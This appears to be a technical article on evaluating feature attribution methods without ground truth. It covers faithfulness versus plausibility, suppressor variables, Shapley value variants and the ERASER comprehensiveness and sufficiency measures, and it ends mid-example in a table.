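# Evaluating explanations of black-box models without ground truth

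## What a feature attribution is and why it has no ground truth

Feature attribution methods explain individual outputs of a machine-learning model. They score each part of an input (each word of a text, each pixel of an image, each field of a loan application) by how much it mattered to the model's output. Attributions are in demand because complex models, above all neural networks, often predict best but are hard even for experts to interpret. Developers use attributions to look for faults, and a doctor might use one to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. In the United States, a creditor who turns down a loan must tell the applicant the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) discusses proposals to generate those notices with explanation algorithms.

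All of these uses require the scores to describe the model accurately, which is hard to check. For an ordinary trained model, nobody has a record of which features mattered. Researchers therefore have no "ground truth" to compare the scores with, and use substitutes instead. This is true even when the owner publishes every parameter, so a "black box" here means any model whose reasons for an output the evaluator does not know.

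### One film review and its scores

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) gave a classifier the line "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", from a collection of IMDb reviews. The classifier was a recurrent neural network, which processes a text word by word, and it gave the positive class a score above 0.998.

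That score is the predicted probability. To compute it, the network first produces an unbounded number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the probabilities add up to one. With two classes, the probability depends only on the gap between the logits. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5 and a gap of about 6.2 gives 0.998, but widening the gap by another 2 adds less than 0.002. A large change in the logits can therefore have little effect on the probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses logits for a different reason, which is that the probability of one class can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall.

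The features here are the nine words. An attribution is a list of nine numbers, one per word, each giving that word's contribution to the output. For example, it might give 0.5 to "brilliant", 0.3 to "moving", 0.1 to "performances" and almost nothing to the rest. A rationale is an explanation made up of a subset of the input, without numbers. Evaluators usually build one from the highest-scoring features of an attribution, so a two-word rationale here would be "brilliant" and "moving". Someone has to choose how many features to keep. In *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) used the average length of the passages that human annotators had marked in each dataset.

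### Where the scores come from

Some networks produce weights that look like importance scores as part of their normal computation. An attention layer gives each word position a weight, with the weights summing to one, and passes the weighted average of the words' internal representations to the final layer. The weight on "brilliant" may not measure that word's importance, partly because earlier layers have already mixed information from the neighbouring words into its representation.

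Gradient methods measure how much the class score would change if one input changed by a tiny amount. They can fail where the model's output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the function's only feature gets no credit for the output. The paper proposes integrated gradients, which averages the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline input, such as a black image, to the real input. It then multiplies each feature's average gradient by that feature's change from the baseline. The resulting scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the real input and the baseline.

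Two other popular methods, LIME and SHAP, need only the model's outputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many copies of the review with random words missing, records the model's output on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, with more weight on copies close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses an idea from game theory. It adds the features one at a time, measures how much each addition changes the expected output, and averages each feature's change over all possible orders. In practice, SHAP implementations approximate this average, since nine words already have 362,880 orders.

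Deleting any words from a review tends to shift a classifier's output, so a shift alone proves little about the attribution that chose the words. Researchers therefore usually add a control that assigns the scores at random. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues removed the top-scored words at several cut-offs and averaged the fall in the predicted probability. The average fall was 0.187 with LIME's scores, 0.142 with gradients and 0.129 with attention. Random scores produced a fall of 0.058, so only the excess over 0.058 can count in a method's favour.

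The methods often disagree about the same output, so someone has to decide which to believe. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports that in an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

### Why the usual benchmark recipe fails

Researchers usually evaluate a machine learning system by collecting inputs, having people label them, and counting how often the system's outputs match the labels. This works well for the film-review classifier. The IMDb test set used in *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) has 4,356 reviews, each labeled positive or negative, so researchers can check every prediction.

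That test set doesn't record which words a trained network used, and no annotator could add this information. A person can tell that a review is positive by reading it, but which words drove the output depends on the particular network. A second network, trained on the same reviews to the same accuracy, may have used other words. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) traces the difficulty of comparing attribution methods to this lack of "perfect" scores. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), on language models that explain their own answers, likewise starts from the premise that ground-truth explanations "are not practically observable".

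Asking for the missing labels is also somewhat circular. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it would not need the explanation. This seems right for the model under study, but researchers can still check a method on another model that they do understand. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with classifiers restricted to at most ten features per input, for which they knew the correct answer. A method that passes such a check may still fail on a large network.

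Without labels, it is hard to tell whether a strange attribution is the fault of the method or the model. Suppose an attribution for the review puts "finch" at the top. The method may be wrong, or the network may really treat the names of admired actors as a sign of a good review, in which case the attribution is correct and the network is at fault. Sundararajan and colleagues could not find an empirical test that distinguished errors in the method from errors in the model or side effects of altering the input. They turned instead to axioms, which are properties that any reasonable method should have. For example, a feature on which the function does not depend must get a score of zero. Axioms can rule out some methods, but they do not establish the right scores for this review.

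Open weights would help less than one might hope. They let us carry out every multiplication that leads to 0.998, but those multiplications don't give us the nine scores. Ribeiro and colleagues note that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly, nobody can be expected to follow why the model made its prediction, "even if individual weights can be inspected". Lundberg and Lee similarly note that a simple model is its own best explanation, but a complex one cannot be because people cannot easily understand it.

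The problem also arises in simple models, such as one that outputs the smaller of two numbers. Suppose the inputs are 1 and 3 and the baseline is 0 and 0, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one at every point along the path from the baseline. SHAP averages over the orders in which the inputs can change from their baseline values to their actual ones. It gives each input half the credit because the output rises only when the second input changes, whichever that is. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, say that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". The correct attribution is in dispute even though the model is fully known. Evaluators of a real network therefore lack an agreed rule for turning a computation into one score per feature, in addition to not knowing what the network computed.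 Open weights could at best supply that knowledge. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions and that its scores are meaningful only relative to them.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg wrote largely to warn against rewarding attributions for matching people's views of which words *ought* to matter. Using those views is a natural fallback when nobody can label the right words for the network. The paper separates two properties that researchers had often confused. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other.

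An explanation can seem implausible to people and still be faithful to the model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. For one post, LIME ranked "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the most important words. These are absurd reasons for calling a text atheist, and a panel of readers would have rated the explanation poorly. But "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the classifier could easily have relied on it. Its accuracy dropped to 57.3% on new web pages about the same two subjects. The implausible explanation was therefore probably faithful, and more useful than a plausible but unfaithful one would have been.

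Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about the opposite error, which is to take a plausible explanation for a faithful one. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, it gives the judge unwarranted confidence. They also reject the suggestion that an explanation must be faithful if it helps people do their work. A system could highlight random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights looked better, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have no connection with how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should involve neither human judgements of quality nor human-provided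 gold labels. They add that explanations from models advertised as "inherently interpretable" should face the same tests as any others.

The film-review results of DeYoung and colleagues suggest that the distinction between agreeing with people and being faithful to the model matters in practice. Attention agreed best with the words that annotators had marked, scoring 0.417 on a measure of how well a ranking puts the marked words first. Gradients scored 0.385 and LIME 0.280, barely above the 0.259 of random scores. The order of the three methods reverses when they are judged by how much the model's predicted probability falls after their top-ranked words are removed. This does not prove that LIME was the most faithful, because the removal test is itself a substitute for the missing ground truth. But an evaluator who chose a method by human agreement would have picked attention, which did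 worst of the three on the removal test.

### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Much of the early argument over faithfulness relied on counter-examples. Jain and Wallace took a negative review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", for which a network had output 0.01 while placing much of its attention on "waste". They then constructed very different attention weights that stressed "was", among other words, and got 0.01 again. They argued that the two words cannot both be responsible, so attention does not explain the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention provides *an* explanation and need not provide the only one. They added that Jain and Wallace had treated the attention weights as independent of the network that computes them. An average IMDb review has 179 words, and with 179 freely chosen weights feeding a single output, other combinations can be expected to give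 the same result.

Jacovi and Goldberg regard refutation by counter-example as unproductive because it will always succeed. An explanation approximates what the model did and loses information by design, so it must differ from the model on some inputs. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which tasks and inputs. A method may be faithful enough for sentiment analysis of film reviews but not for question answering, or reliable only in some regions of the input space.

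This position is sensible, but "sufficiently faithful" means little without a scale, and Jacovi and Goldberg left it to the research community to build one. That work is still largely undone. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), most work either repeats the informal definition or equates faithfulness with whatever a specific test measures. Shanklin and colleagues note that Jacovi and Goldberg themselves later called the requirement "vague and incomplete".

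### Disturbing the input

Most of those tests rest on an idea that Jacovi and Goldberg discuss as erasure. If certain features mattered to an output, disturbing them should change it. For the invented attribution above, the evaluator deletes "brilliant" and "moving", feeds the network "and performances by tom and peter finch", and checks how far the probability falls from 0.998. A large drop supports the attribution. The evaluator can also keep only "brilliant" and "moving" and check whether the probability stays high. DeYoung and colleagues turned these two checks into measures called comprehensiveness and sufficiency, respectively. With images, evaluators blank out pixels in order of their scores and measure how quickly the output falls. None of this requires human opinion about good reasons or access to the network's internals, since the evaluator only compares the model's outputs on different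 inputs.

It does assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg list without endorsing. In language, the parts often don't contribute independently. If either "brilliant" or "moving" would be enough for a positive verdict, deleting "brilliant" alone may leave the probability close to 0.998, even though the network used the word.

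## Importance in the world, reliance of a model, and human judgement

The claim that the network used "brilliant" is about the network, but it is easy to confuse with two others. One is that "brilliant" really is a sign of a positive review, which depends on how reviewers write, not on the network. The other is that readers find "brilliant" a plausible reason for calling a review positive. The same nine scores can be right about the network even if they are wrong about reviews, so an evaluator has to say whether the scores should describe the network, the reviews or readers' judgments.

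### Three targets

The claim about reviews concerns the data-generating process, meaning whatever produces the inputs and the correct answers. Here that is people who watch films, write about them and rate them. A feature can matter to the correct answer, or outcome, in several senses. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, separate these senses by stating what it would take for a feature *not* to matter:

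- Marginal irrelevance: the feature on its own carries no information about the outcome.
- Conditional irrelevance: the feature adds no information for someone who already knows all the other features.
- Predictive irrelevance: within a chosen class of models, the best one without the feature has the same expected error as the best one with it.
- Causal irrelevance: setting the feature to another value by intervention would not change how likely each outcome is.

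A feature can be relevant in the marginal sense without having a causal effect on the outcome. For example, a fever is evidence of flu, but lowering the fever with a pill does not cure the flu.

The claim about the network doesn't require any of this. Raskutti and colleagues call a feature functionally irrelevant if the model's output never changes when that feature alone changes. One can also check this only for inputs close to a given one, or check only the slope at a single point. These checks can give different answers, as they do for the function that rises and then levels off.

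There is no comparable formula for human judgement, and evaluators usually use the words annotators have marked. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) points out that people commonly accept each other's explanations without a guarantee of correctness, and judge them by their coherence instead.

### Measuring a model's reliance

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turn reliance into a number by scrambling a feature. They take a finished model and a loss, which is a measure of how wrong a prediction is, such as the squared error. Now draw two cases at random. Give the model one of them, but with the feature of interest copied from the other, and compare the output with the correct answer for the original case. The feature still takes values that occur in the data, but they no longer have anything to do with the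 case. Then:

model reliance = (expected loss with the feature scrambled) ÷ (expected loss with the feature intact)

A ratio of 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the loss. The ratio can be below 1 if, for example, the model treats a feature as rising with the outcome when it actually falls, so that scrambling it reduces the loss. To estimate the ratio from 1,000 cases, one can combine each case with the feature value of every other case, which gives 999,000 combinations, and average the losses. Fisher and colleagues also discuss using the difference between the two losses, and most of their results also hold for it. Only the difference works for a model that makes no errors, because the ratio would require dividing by zero.

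Model reliance is an average over many cases, whereas an attribution concerns one output, but both describe a particular model. Refitting the model without a feature compares two models, so it does not measure how much either relies on that feature.

Equally accurate models can rely on different features. Suppose a table lists everyone's height in both centimetres and inches. One model uses only the centimetres and another uses only the inches, and they make the same prediction for everybody. Scrambling the inches column ruins the second model's predictions but doesn't change the first's. The column's importance "for predicting the outcome" is therefore undefined until someone specifies a model.

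Fisher and colleagues respond by studying many models at once. They take every model in a class whose expected loss is within a small margin of a reference model's, and define model class reliance as the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on the feature among these models. If the highest value is low, no good model in the class relies heavily on the feature, and analysts can drop it with little loss in performance. If the lowest is high, every good model in the class relies heavily on it.

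They applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They could not inspect COMPAS, so they examined how much any model that predicts its scores fairly well could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them are probably not the dominant factors in the scores. This conclusion assumes that the class of models they studied contains at least one that performs well and relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does.

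Disagreement of this kind seems to be common. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP scores between models that gave the same predictions, over 24 datasets and 93,510 comparisons. In 35.4% of the pairs, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was below 0.5. Models of different families, such as decision trees and linear models, agreed less than models of the same family. One reason is that a linear model cannot represent a product of two features, such as education times experience, so it spreads the effect over those features and any that correlate with them. The preprint describes a defendant whom two models both rate as high-risk, one mainly because of prior convictions and the other mainly because of age. The paired models gave the same yes-or-no verdict, but they may well be different functions with different probabilities. In that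 case, both sets of scores can be correct, each about its own model.

This also creates an opportunity for abuse. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) introduces "explanation hackability", a measure of how far someone can choose the explanation by choosing a model from a near-optimal set, without losing performance.

### Suppressor variables

A single model with perfect accuracy can also rely on a feature that has nothing to do with the outcome. Suppose a factory fills glass jars with jam. One scale weighs the full jar, another weighs the same jar empty, and the model must output the weight of the jam. Let s be the weight of the jam and d the weight of the empty jar, so the inputs are x1 = s + d and x2 = d. Assume the amount of jam doesn't depend on the weight of the jar, so s and d are independent. The exact model is x1 − x2.

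Suppose a jar contains 100 grams of jam and its glass weighs 200 grams. In hundreds of grams, s = 1 and d = 2, so the inputs are x1 = 3 and x2 = 2, and the output is 1. If an evaluator sets x2 to zero, the output rises to 3, which corresponds to 300 grams of jam instead of the actual 100. Setting x1 to zero instead lowers the output to −2. The output changes by 2 in the first case and by 3 in the second, so by this test x2 is two-thirds as important as x1.

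Fisher and colleagues' measure, in its difference form, gives a similar result. Scrambling x2 replaces the jar's weight with another jar's, so the model's error is the difference between two jar weights, and the expected squared error is twice the variance of d. For x1, it is twice the sum of the variances of d and s. If jars vary much more in weight than portions of jam do, the two figures are almost equal.

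Yet the weight of the empty jar carries no information about the jam. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to suppress noise in another feature. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) extends the same construction, with s equal to 1 or −1, to two features with correlated noise, and derives algebraically what popular attribution methods give for the best possible classifier. Gradients, LIME, integrated gradients and the usual forms of SHAP all give the suppressor a nonzero score. So do scrambling and pixel flipping, which removes features and measures the loss of accuracy. Looking only at the top-scored features doesn't solve the problem, since the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature.

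Suppressors can occur naturally. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Baseline blood pressure varies with age, so a good model must adjust the reading for the patient's age. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives a numerical example in which a patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. A reading of 125 is what one would expect from a diabetic who had eaten nothing, and also from a healthy person who had eaten 100 units. Once the reading is known, high carbohydrate intake is therefore evidence against diabetes, and it gets a negative Shapley value. A reader who took that value as a fact about health might conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

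Haufe and colleagues use such cases to criticize how people rely on attributions to check models, make scientific discoveries and decide where to intervene. They argue that all three uses assume that a feature with a non-zero score is statistically associated with the outcome, which many popular methods do not guarantee. Removal tests do not detect this failure, because removing a suppressor does make the model worse, so a method that scores it highly will look faithful. They even question whether "using a feature" has a clear meaning. In the jam factory, the model's output is statistically independent of x2. Swapping the jar for a heavier one would leave the output unchanged, because x1 and x2 would rise together. To change the output through x2, someone would have to change its value inside the computer while holding x1 fixed.

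The examples prove that a feature with a high score need not be associated with the outcome, but not that the score is wrong about the model, which would give absurd answers without x2. Association is also too narrow as a general definition of importance. Suppose two fair coins are tossed and the outcome is whether they match. Neither coin alone is associated with the outcome, but together they determine it, and a method that scored only associated features would have to give both coins zero. Martin and Haufe accept that looking at features singly is not enough, and Wilming and colleagues call their own association-based definition tentative. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found in simulations that many methods fail to reject suppressors, but says that how much suppressors distort explanations in practice is hard to estimate and may differ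 considerably between fields.

### The argument against scores that use only the model

The jam factory example also raises the more general question of whether a score computed from only a model's outputs, an input and an explanation can measure importance in the world. Removal tests such as comprehensiveness and sufficiency produce scores of this kind.

1. A score computed only from a model's outputs, an input and an explanation has the same value in any two worlds that yield the same model.
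2. Two worlds can yield the same model and differ in which features matter to the outcome.
3. A measure of importance in the world would have to differ between such worlds.
4. So no such score measures importance in the world.

The first premise is true by construction, since nothing in the calculation has changed. For the second, we can compare the factory with a football league. Let x1 be the goals a team scores and x2 the goals it concedes, and suppose that these are independent. The outcome is the goal difference, so the exact model is again x1 − x2. A team that wins 3–2 has inputs 3 and 2 and output 1, and setting x2 to zero changes the output to 3. Every number matches the jam example, but goals conceded matter to the goal difference, whereas the weight of the empty jar gives no information about the jam. Haufe and colleagues likewise observe that weights that cancel noise in one dataset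 would combine separate pieces of information about the outcome if the features were independent.

| Does x2 matter? | Weight of the empty jar | Goals conceded |
|---|---|---|
| On its own, as information about the outcome | No | Yes |
| As information for someone who knows x1 | Yes | Yes |
| To the error of the best possible model | Yes | Yes |
| As a cause of the outcome | No | Yes |
| To the output of the model x1 − x2 | Yes | Yes |

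The two worlds differ only in the marginal and causal senses. To show a difference in the other two senses, we need a model that is wrong about its world. Suppose a second factory wants the gross weight, x1, but someone filled its training records with net weights by mistake. Training again yields x1 − x2, although x2 adds no information about the gross weight once we know x1. The removal test gives the same numbers.

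None of this is a reason not to use the scores to study the model. The model x1 − x2 depends on x2 in the same way in all three places, so a measure of its reliance on x2 for a given input *should* be the same in each.

One might object that evaluators mostly study accurate models, not ones trained on faulty records, and that an accurate model must have picked up something true about the world. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) makes this idea precise by defining a feature's true importance as its importance to the model with the lowest possible expected loss. A trained model's importance scores are then estimates of the true importance, and their errors partly reflect how far that model falls short of the best one. Simulations in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (2026) provide some support. They compared a feature's importance to a fitted model with its importance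 in the population. The two were similar when the fitted model matched the process that generated the data, and could differ materially when it did not.

This seems right, but it does not make the scores a measure of importance in the world. A model's accuracy is a further fact about the world that the score does not include, so the evaluator has to establish it separately. An accurate model and a useless one can get identical removal scores. Even a perfectly accurate model can rely on a feature that is not important in the marginal or causal sense. The jam model has no error, and it relies on x2 because perfect accuracy requires it. In the example with two height columns, several models are also equally good, and a feature's importance depends on which one we examine.

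### True to the model or true to the data

Another objection is that removal tests need not ignore the data. Setting x2 to zero is crude, and an evaluator could instead replace it with realistic values. Researchers have argued over what counts as realistic, mainly in connection with SHAP, which has to estimate the model's output when only some of the features are given.

There are two main ways to fill in the missing features. The *interventional* approach draws their values from the data without regard to the remaining features. The *observational* (or conditional) approach draws them from cases whose remaining features are similar to those of the present case. According to Sarpong and Commey, interventional values show what would happen to the prediction if we forced a feature to its baseline, while observational values show how the expected prediction changes when we learn the feature's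 value.

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for the interventional approach with a small example. Two features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and always agree, and the model outputs the first. When both are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, leaving 0.5 of credit to divide between the features. Interventional values give all of it to the first feature. Observational values give 0.25 to each, even though the model never reads the second, because anyone who learns that the second feature is 1 can infer that the first is too.

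Janzing and colleagues consider this simply wrong. They treat the model as a machine whose inputs cause its output, and say they make no claim about causes outside the computer.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that neither interventional nor observational values are right in general. They call the first "true to the model" and the second "true to the data". They trained a linear model on a survey of 25,535 Americans to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference as inputs, but not body mass index. Interventional values gave body mass index zero importance, while observational values gave it some because it correlates with features the model uses. That is an error if the question is which inputs the model uses, but it could be useful to an auditor who wants to know whether a model depends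 indirectly on a sensitive attribute that its developers left out.

Chen and colleagues then tested the two options on two tasks. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan default and let imaginary applicants set their highest-ranked features to the average value. The predicted risk fell much faster with interventional rankings. This was inevitable because, in a linear model, the interventional value of a feature is the change in output from setting that feature to its average. In the second, they took real gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes, out of 1,000, plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep only a few features from each correlated group. Observational values recovered more of the 40 genes because they also assigned importance to genes that correlated with the ones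 the lasso had kept. Interventional values did about as well when the researchers switched to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for the observational values took six hours.

Bringing in the data partly defeats the argument above. An observational score uses the distribution of the features, so it can differ between worlds that share a model, and the first premise no longer holds for it. Suppose the jam and the jar each weigh 1 on average, with the same bell-shaped spread. A full jar weighing 3 would then be expected to hold 1.5 of jam, and the observational Shapley value of x2 for our jar is −0.25. In the football league, with an average of one goal scored and one conceded, it is −1. The jar still gets a non-zero score, which agrees with what Wilming and colleagues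 found for observational SHAP.

Combining this with the appeal to accuracy gets us further. If a model outputs the true expected outcome for every input, and we also know how the features are distributed, we can calculate the expected outcome given any subset of the features. An evaluator could then discover that the expected weight of jam is the same whatever the jar weighs. Methods that take this route exist. Wilming and colleagues show that one of them, which scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, gives their suppressor exactly zero. (It would also give zero to each of the two coins.)

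Neither approach can establish what causes what. Flu causes fever, but a world in which fever caused flu could produce the same table of patients, and hence the same model and the same scores. Martin and Haufe note that observations alone do not generally reveal causal structure. Their method gives the breakfast no importance, but only because someone supplies a diagram showing that carbohydrates and diabetes both affect blood glucose. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) also uses causal knowledge about the features, since changing one feature in the world may change others. Its values match the interventional ones if two features are correlated only because they share a common cause, but generally differ from them if one feature causes the other.

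### Which target for which purpose

Someone debugging a model wants to know which features it relies on. The newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting" was faulty whatever that word's role in the world. Haufe and colleagues agree that a developer who wants to discard unused inputs mainly needs to know which features the model uses. A rejected loan applicant is in a similar position, since the bank's model made the decision. But advice on how to become less likely to default requires causal knowledge, because changing an entry on the form may change the model's output without making the applicant any more likely to repay.

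Auditing for discrimination is harder, because a model can rely on a protected attribute either to favour a group or to correct for an unfair advantage. Suppose a test score x1 is the sum of ability and an unearned advantage that depends only on an applicant's group, and x2 records that advantage. The model x1 − x2 subtracts the advantage, so its output is independent of group. It satisfies demographic parity, which Raskutti and colleagues express as the marginal irrelevance of the protected attribute to the prediction. Deleting x2 leaves x1, which favours the advantaged group, so a regulator who banned any reliance on the attribute would ban the fairer model. Measuring reliance is still a sensible start to an audit, but the regulator also has to find out how the attribute is related to the other variables in the data.

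When the goal is to learn about a disease, a model's reliance on a gene matters only so far as it reveals something about patients. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) treats it as established that equally accurate models of gene expression identify different genes as important. A list of top genes from one model is therefore weak evidence, and some of the listed genes may be suppressors. Ranges of reliance across many good models, like those of Fisher and colleagues, are a better guide to which genes carry predictive information. Choosing a drug target requires knowing which genes are important in the causal sense, which takes experiments or defensible causal assumptions.

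Human judgement is the right target when the question is about people, for instance whether doctors can follow an explanation. It is a poor check on the other two targets because, as Haufe and colleagues point out, a model may have found a pattern that no expert knew about. They also cite work in which people accepted an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Wilming and colleagues add that people who hear that a feature is "important" usually assume it is associated with the outcome. In the blood-pressure example, a doctor who sees a high score for age may wrongly conclude that the disease is more common at certain ages. The score is correct about the model, but the model uses age only to interpret the blood-pressure reading.

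## How comprehensiveness and sufficiency are computed

Researchers usually use removal tests to check whether an attribution describes the model. They first developed these tests for images and later adapted them to text.

### Damaging an image step by step

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, wanted to compare heatmaps, which are attributions for images drawn as coloured overlays, without asking people which looked right. An earlier test had flipped single pixels in images whose pixels were either on or off. Samek and colleagues extended it to colour photographs:

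1. Rank small squares of the image, each 9 by 9 pixels, from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Fill the top square with random colours and run the network again.
3. Do the same to the next square, leaving the earlier damage in place, and continue for 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image.
4. After each step, note how far the network's score for the class it originally predicted has fallen. Average these falls over all steps and images.

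In symbols, if f(x₀) is the score for the intact image, f(xₖ) the score after k squares, and L the number of squares, then for one image:

AOPC = [ (f(x₀) − f(x₀)) + (f(x₀) − f(x₁)) + … + (f(x₀) − f(x_L)) ] ÷ (L + 1)

AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". If we plot the score against the number of damaged squares, a heatmap that ranks the important squares first makes the curve drop early and leaves a large area above it. Suppose two heatmaps pick out the same three squares in different orders. With the first, the score has fallen by 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 after the successive steps, and with the second by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. The total damage is the same, but the first heatmap has an AOPC of 0.525 and the second only 0.3. (The sums are divided by four because the formula counts the intact image as a step with a fall of zero.)

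Samek and colleagues ran the test on 5,040 images from each of three collections, with a random order of squares as the baseline. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the units of each layer, did best on all three. Gradients did worse than the random order on one collection.

In the paper that introduced AOPC, Samek and colleagues also warn that the quality of a heatmap depends on the classifier as well as on the attribution method, since a random classifier gives random heatmaps. They followed one network through its training and found that its AOPC correlated with its performance, so they suggested that AOPC might also help to assess networks, at least those with the same structure.

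### Two formulas for text

In ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues adapted the test to text. They deleted tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes) instead of overwriting squares, as Samek and colleagues had done. They also tested the rationale on its own. They credit earlier work on text for both checks, including a 2007 paper by Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko that created "contrast" examples by removing the rationale.

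Let x be the full text, r the rationale and j the class that the model predicts for x. Write m(x)ⱼ for the probability that the model gives to class j when it reads x. Then:

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x without r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r alone)ⱼ

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model became much less confident without the rationale. Low sufficiency is good because it means the model lost little confidence when it had only the rationale. The name "sufficiency" is confusing at first, since a rationale that suffices perfectly has a sufficiency of zero. Both scores measure confidence in the same class j, even if the model would predict another class from the shortened text.

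For example, the classifier gave the review "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch" a 0.998 probability of being positive. The other probabilities below are invented. The rationale from one attribution is "brilliant" and "moving", and the rationale from another is "tom" and "finch".

| Rationale | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with it alone | Sufficiency |
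|---|---|---|---|---|
| brilliant, moving | 0.610 | 0.388 | 0.990 | 0.008 |
| tom, finch | 0.997 | 0.001 | 0.540 | 0.458 |

The first rationale wins on both measures.

Either measure can be negative. If the rationale for classifying a review as positive is only the word "slow", deleting that word may well raise the probability of the positive class, which would make comprehensiveness negative. DeYoung and colleagues call this counter-intuitive, because the rationale was supposed to be the reason for the prediction.

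Because the formulas use probabilities, they can also hide large changes in the logits. If removing a rationale cuts the gap between the logits from 6.2 to 4.2, the probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.985, so comprehensiveness is 0.013.

### Choosing how much to remove

DeYoung and colleagues turn an attribution into a rationale by keeping the k highest-scored tokens. A rationale that consists of the whole text has a sufficiency of zero, so letting methods choose their own k would reward long rationales. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) notes that comprehensiveness naturally rises and sufficiency falls as the rationale includes a larger share of the words.

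ERASER first set k using the average length of the human rationales. In the film reviews used for training, annotators had marked 9.35% of the text, about 72 tokens in a review of average length. Human judgement therefore affects the test, but only by determining how much text to remove. This method also makes k depend on the instructions to the annotators. They had marked 7.45% of the text in the ordinary validation reviews, but when DeYoung and colleagues had people mark *all* the supporting evidence in 50 validation reviews, the share was 19.1%.

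The second solution was to try several values of k and average the results, as Samek and colleagues had done with squares. ERASER uses the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens. Suppose a review has 100 tokens and the model gives its class a probability of 0.95. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Top-ranked tokens in the rationale | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
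| Probability without them | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Fall | 0 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Probability with them alone | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Fall | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.02 | −0.01 |

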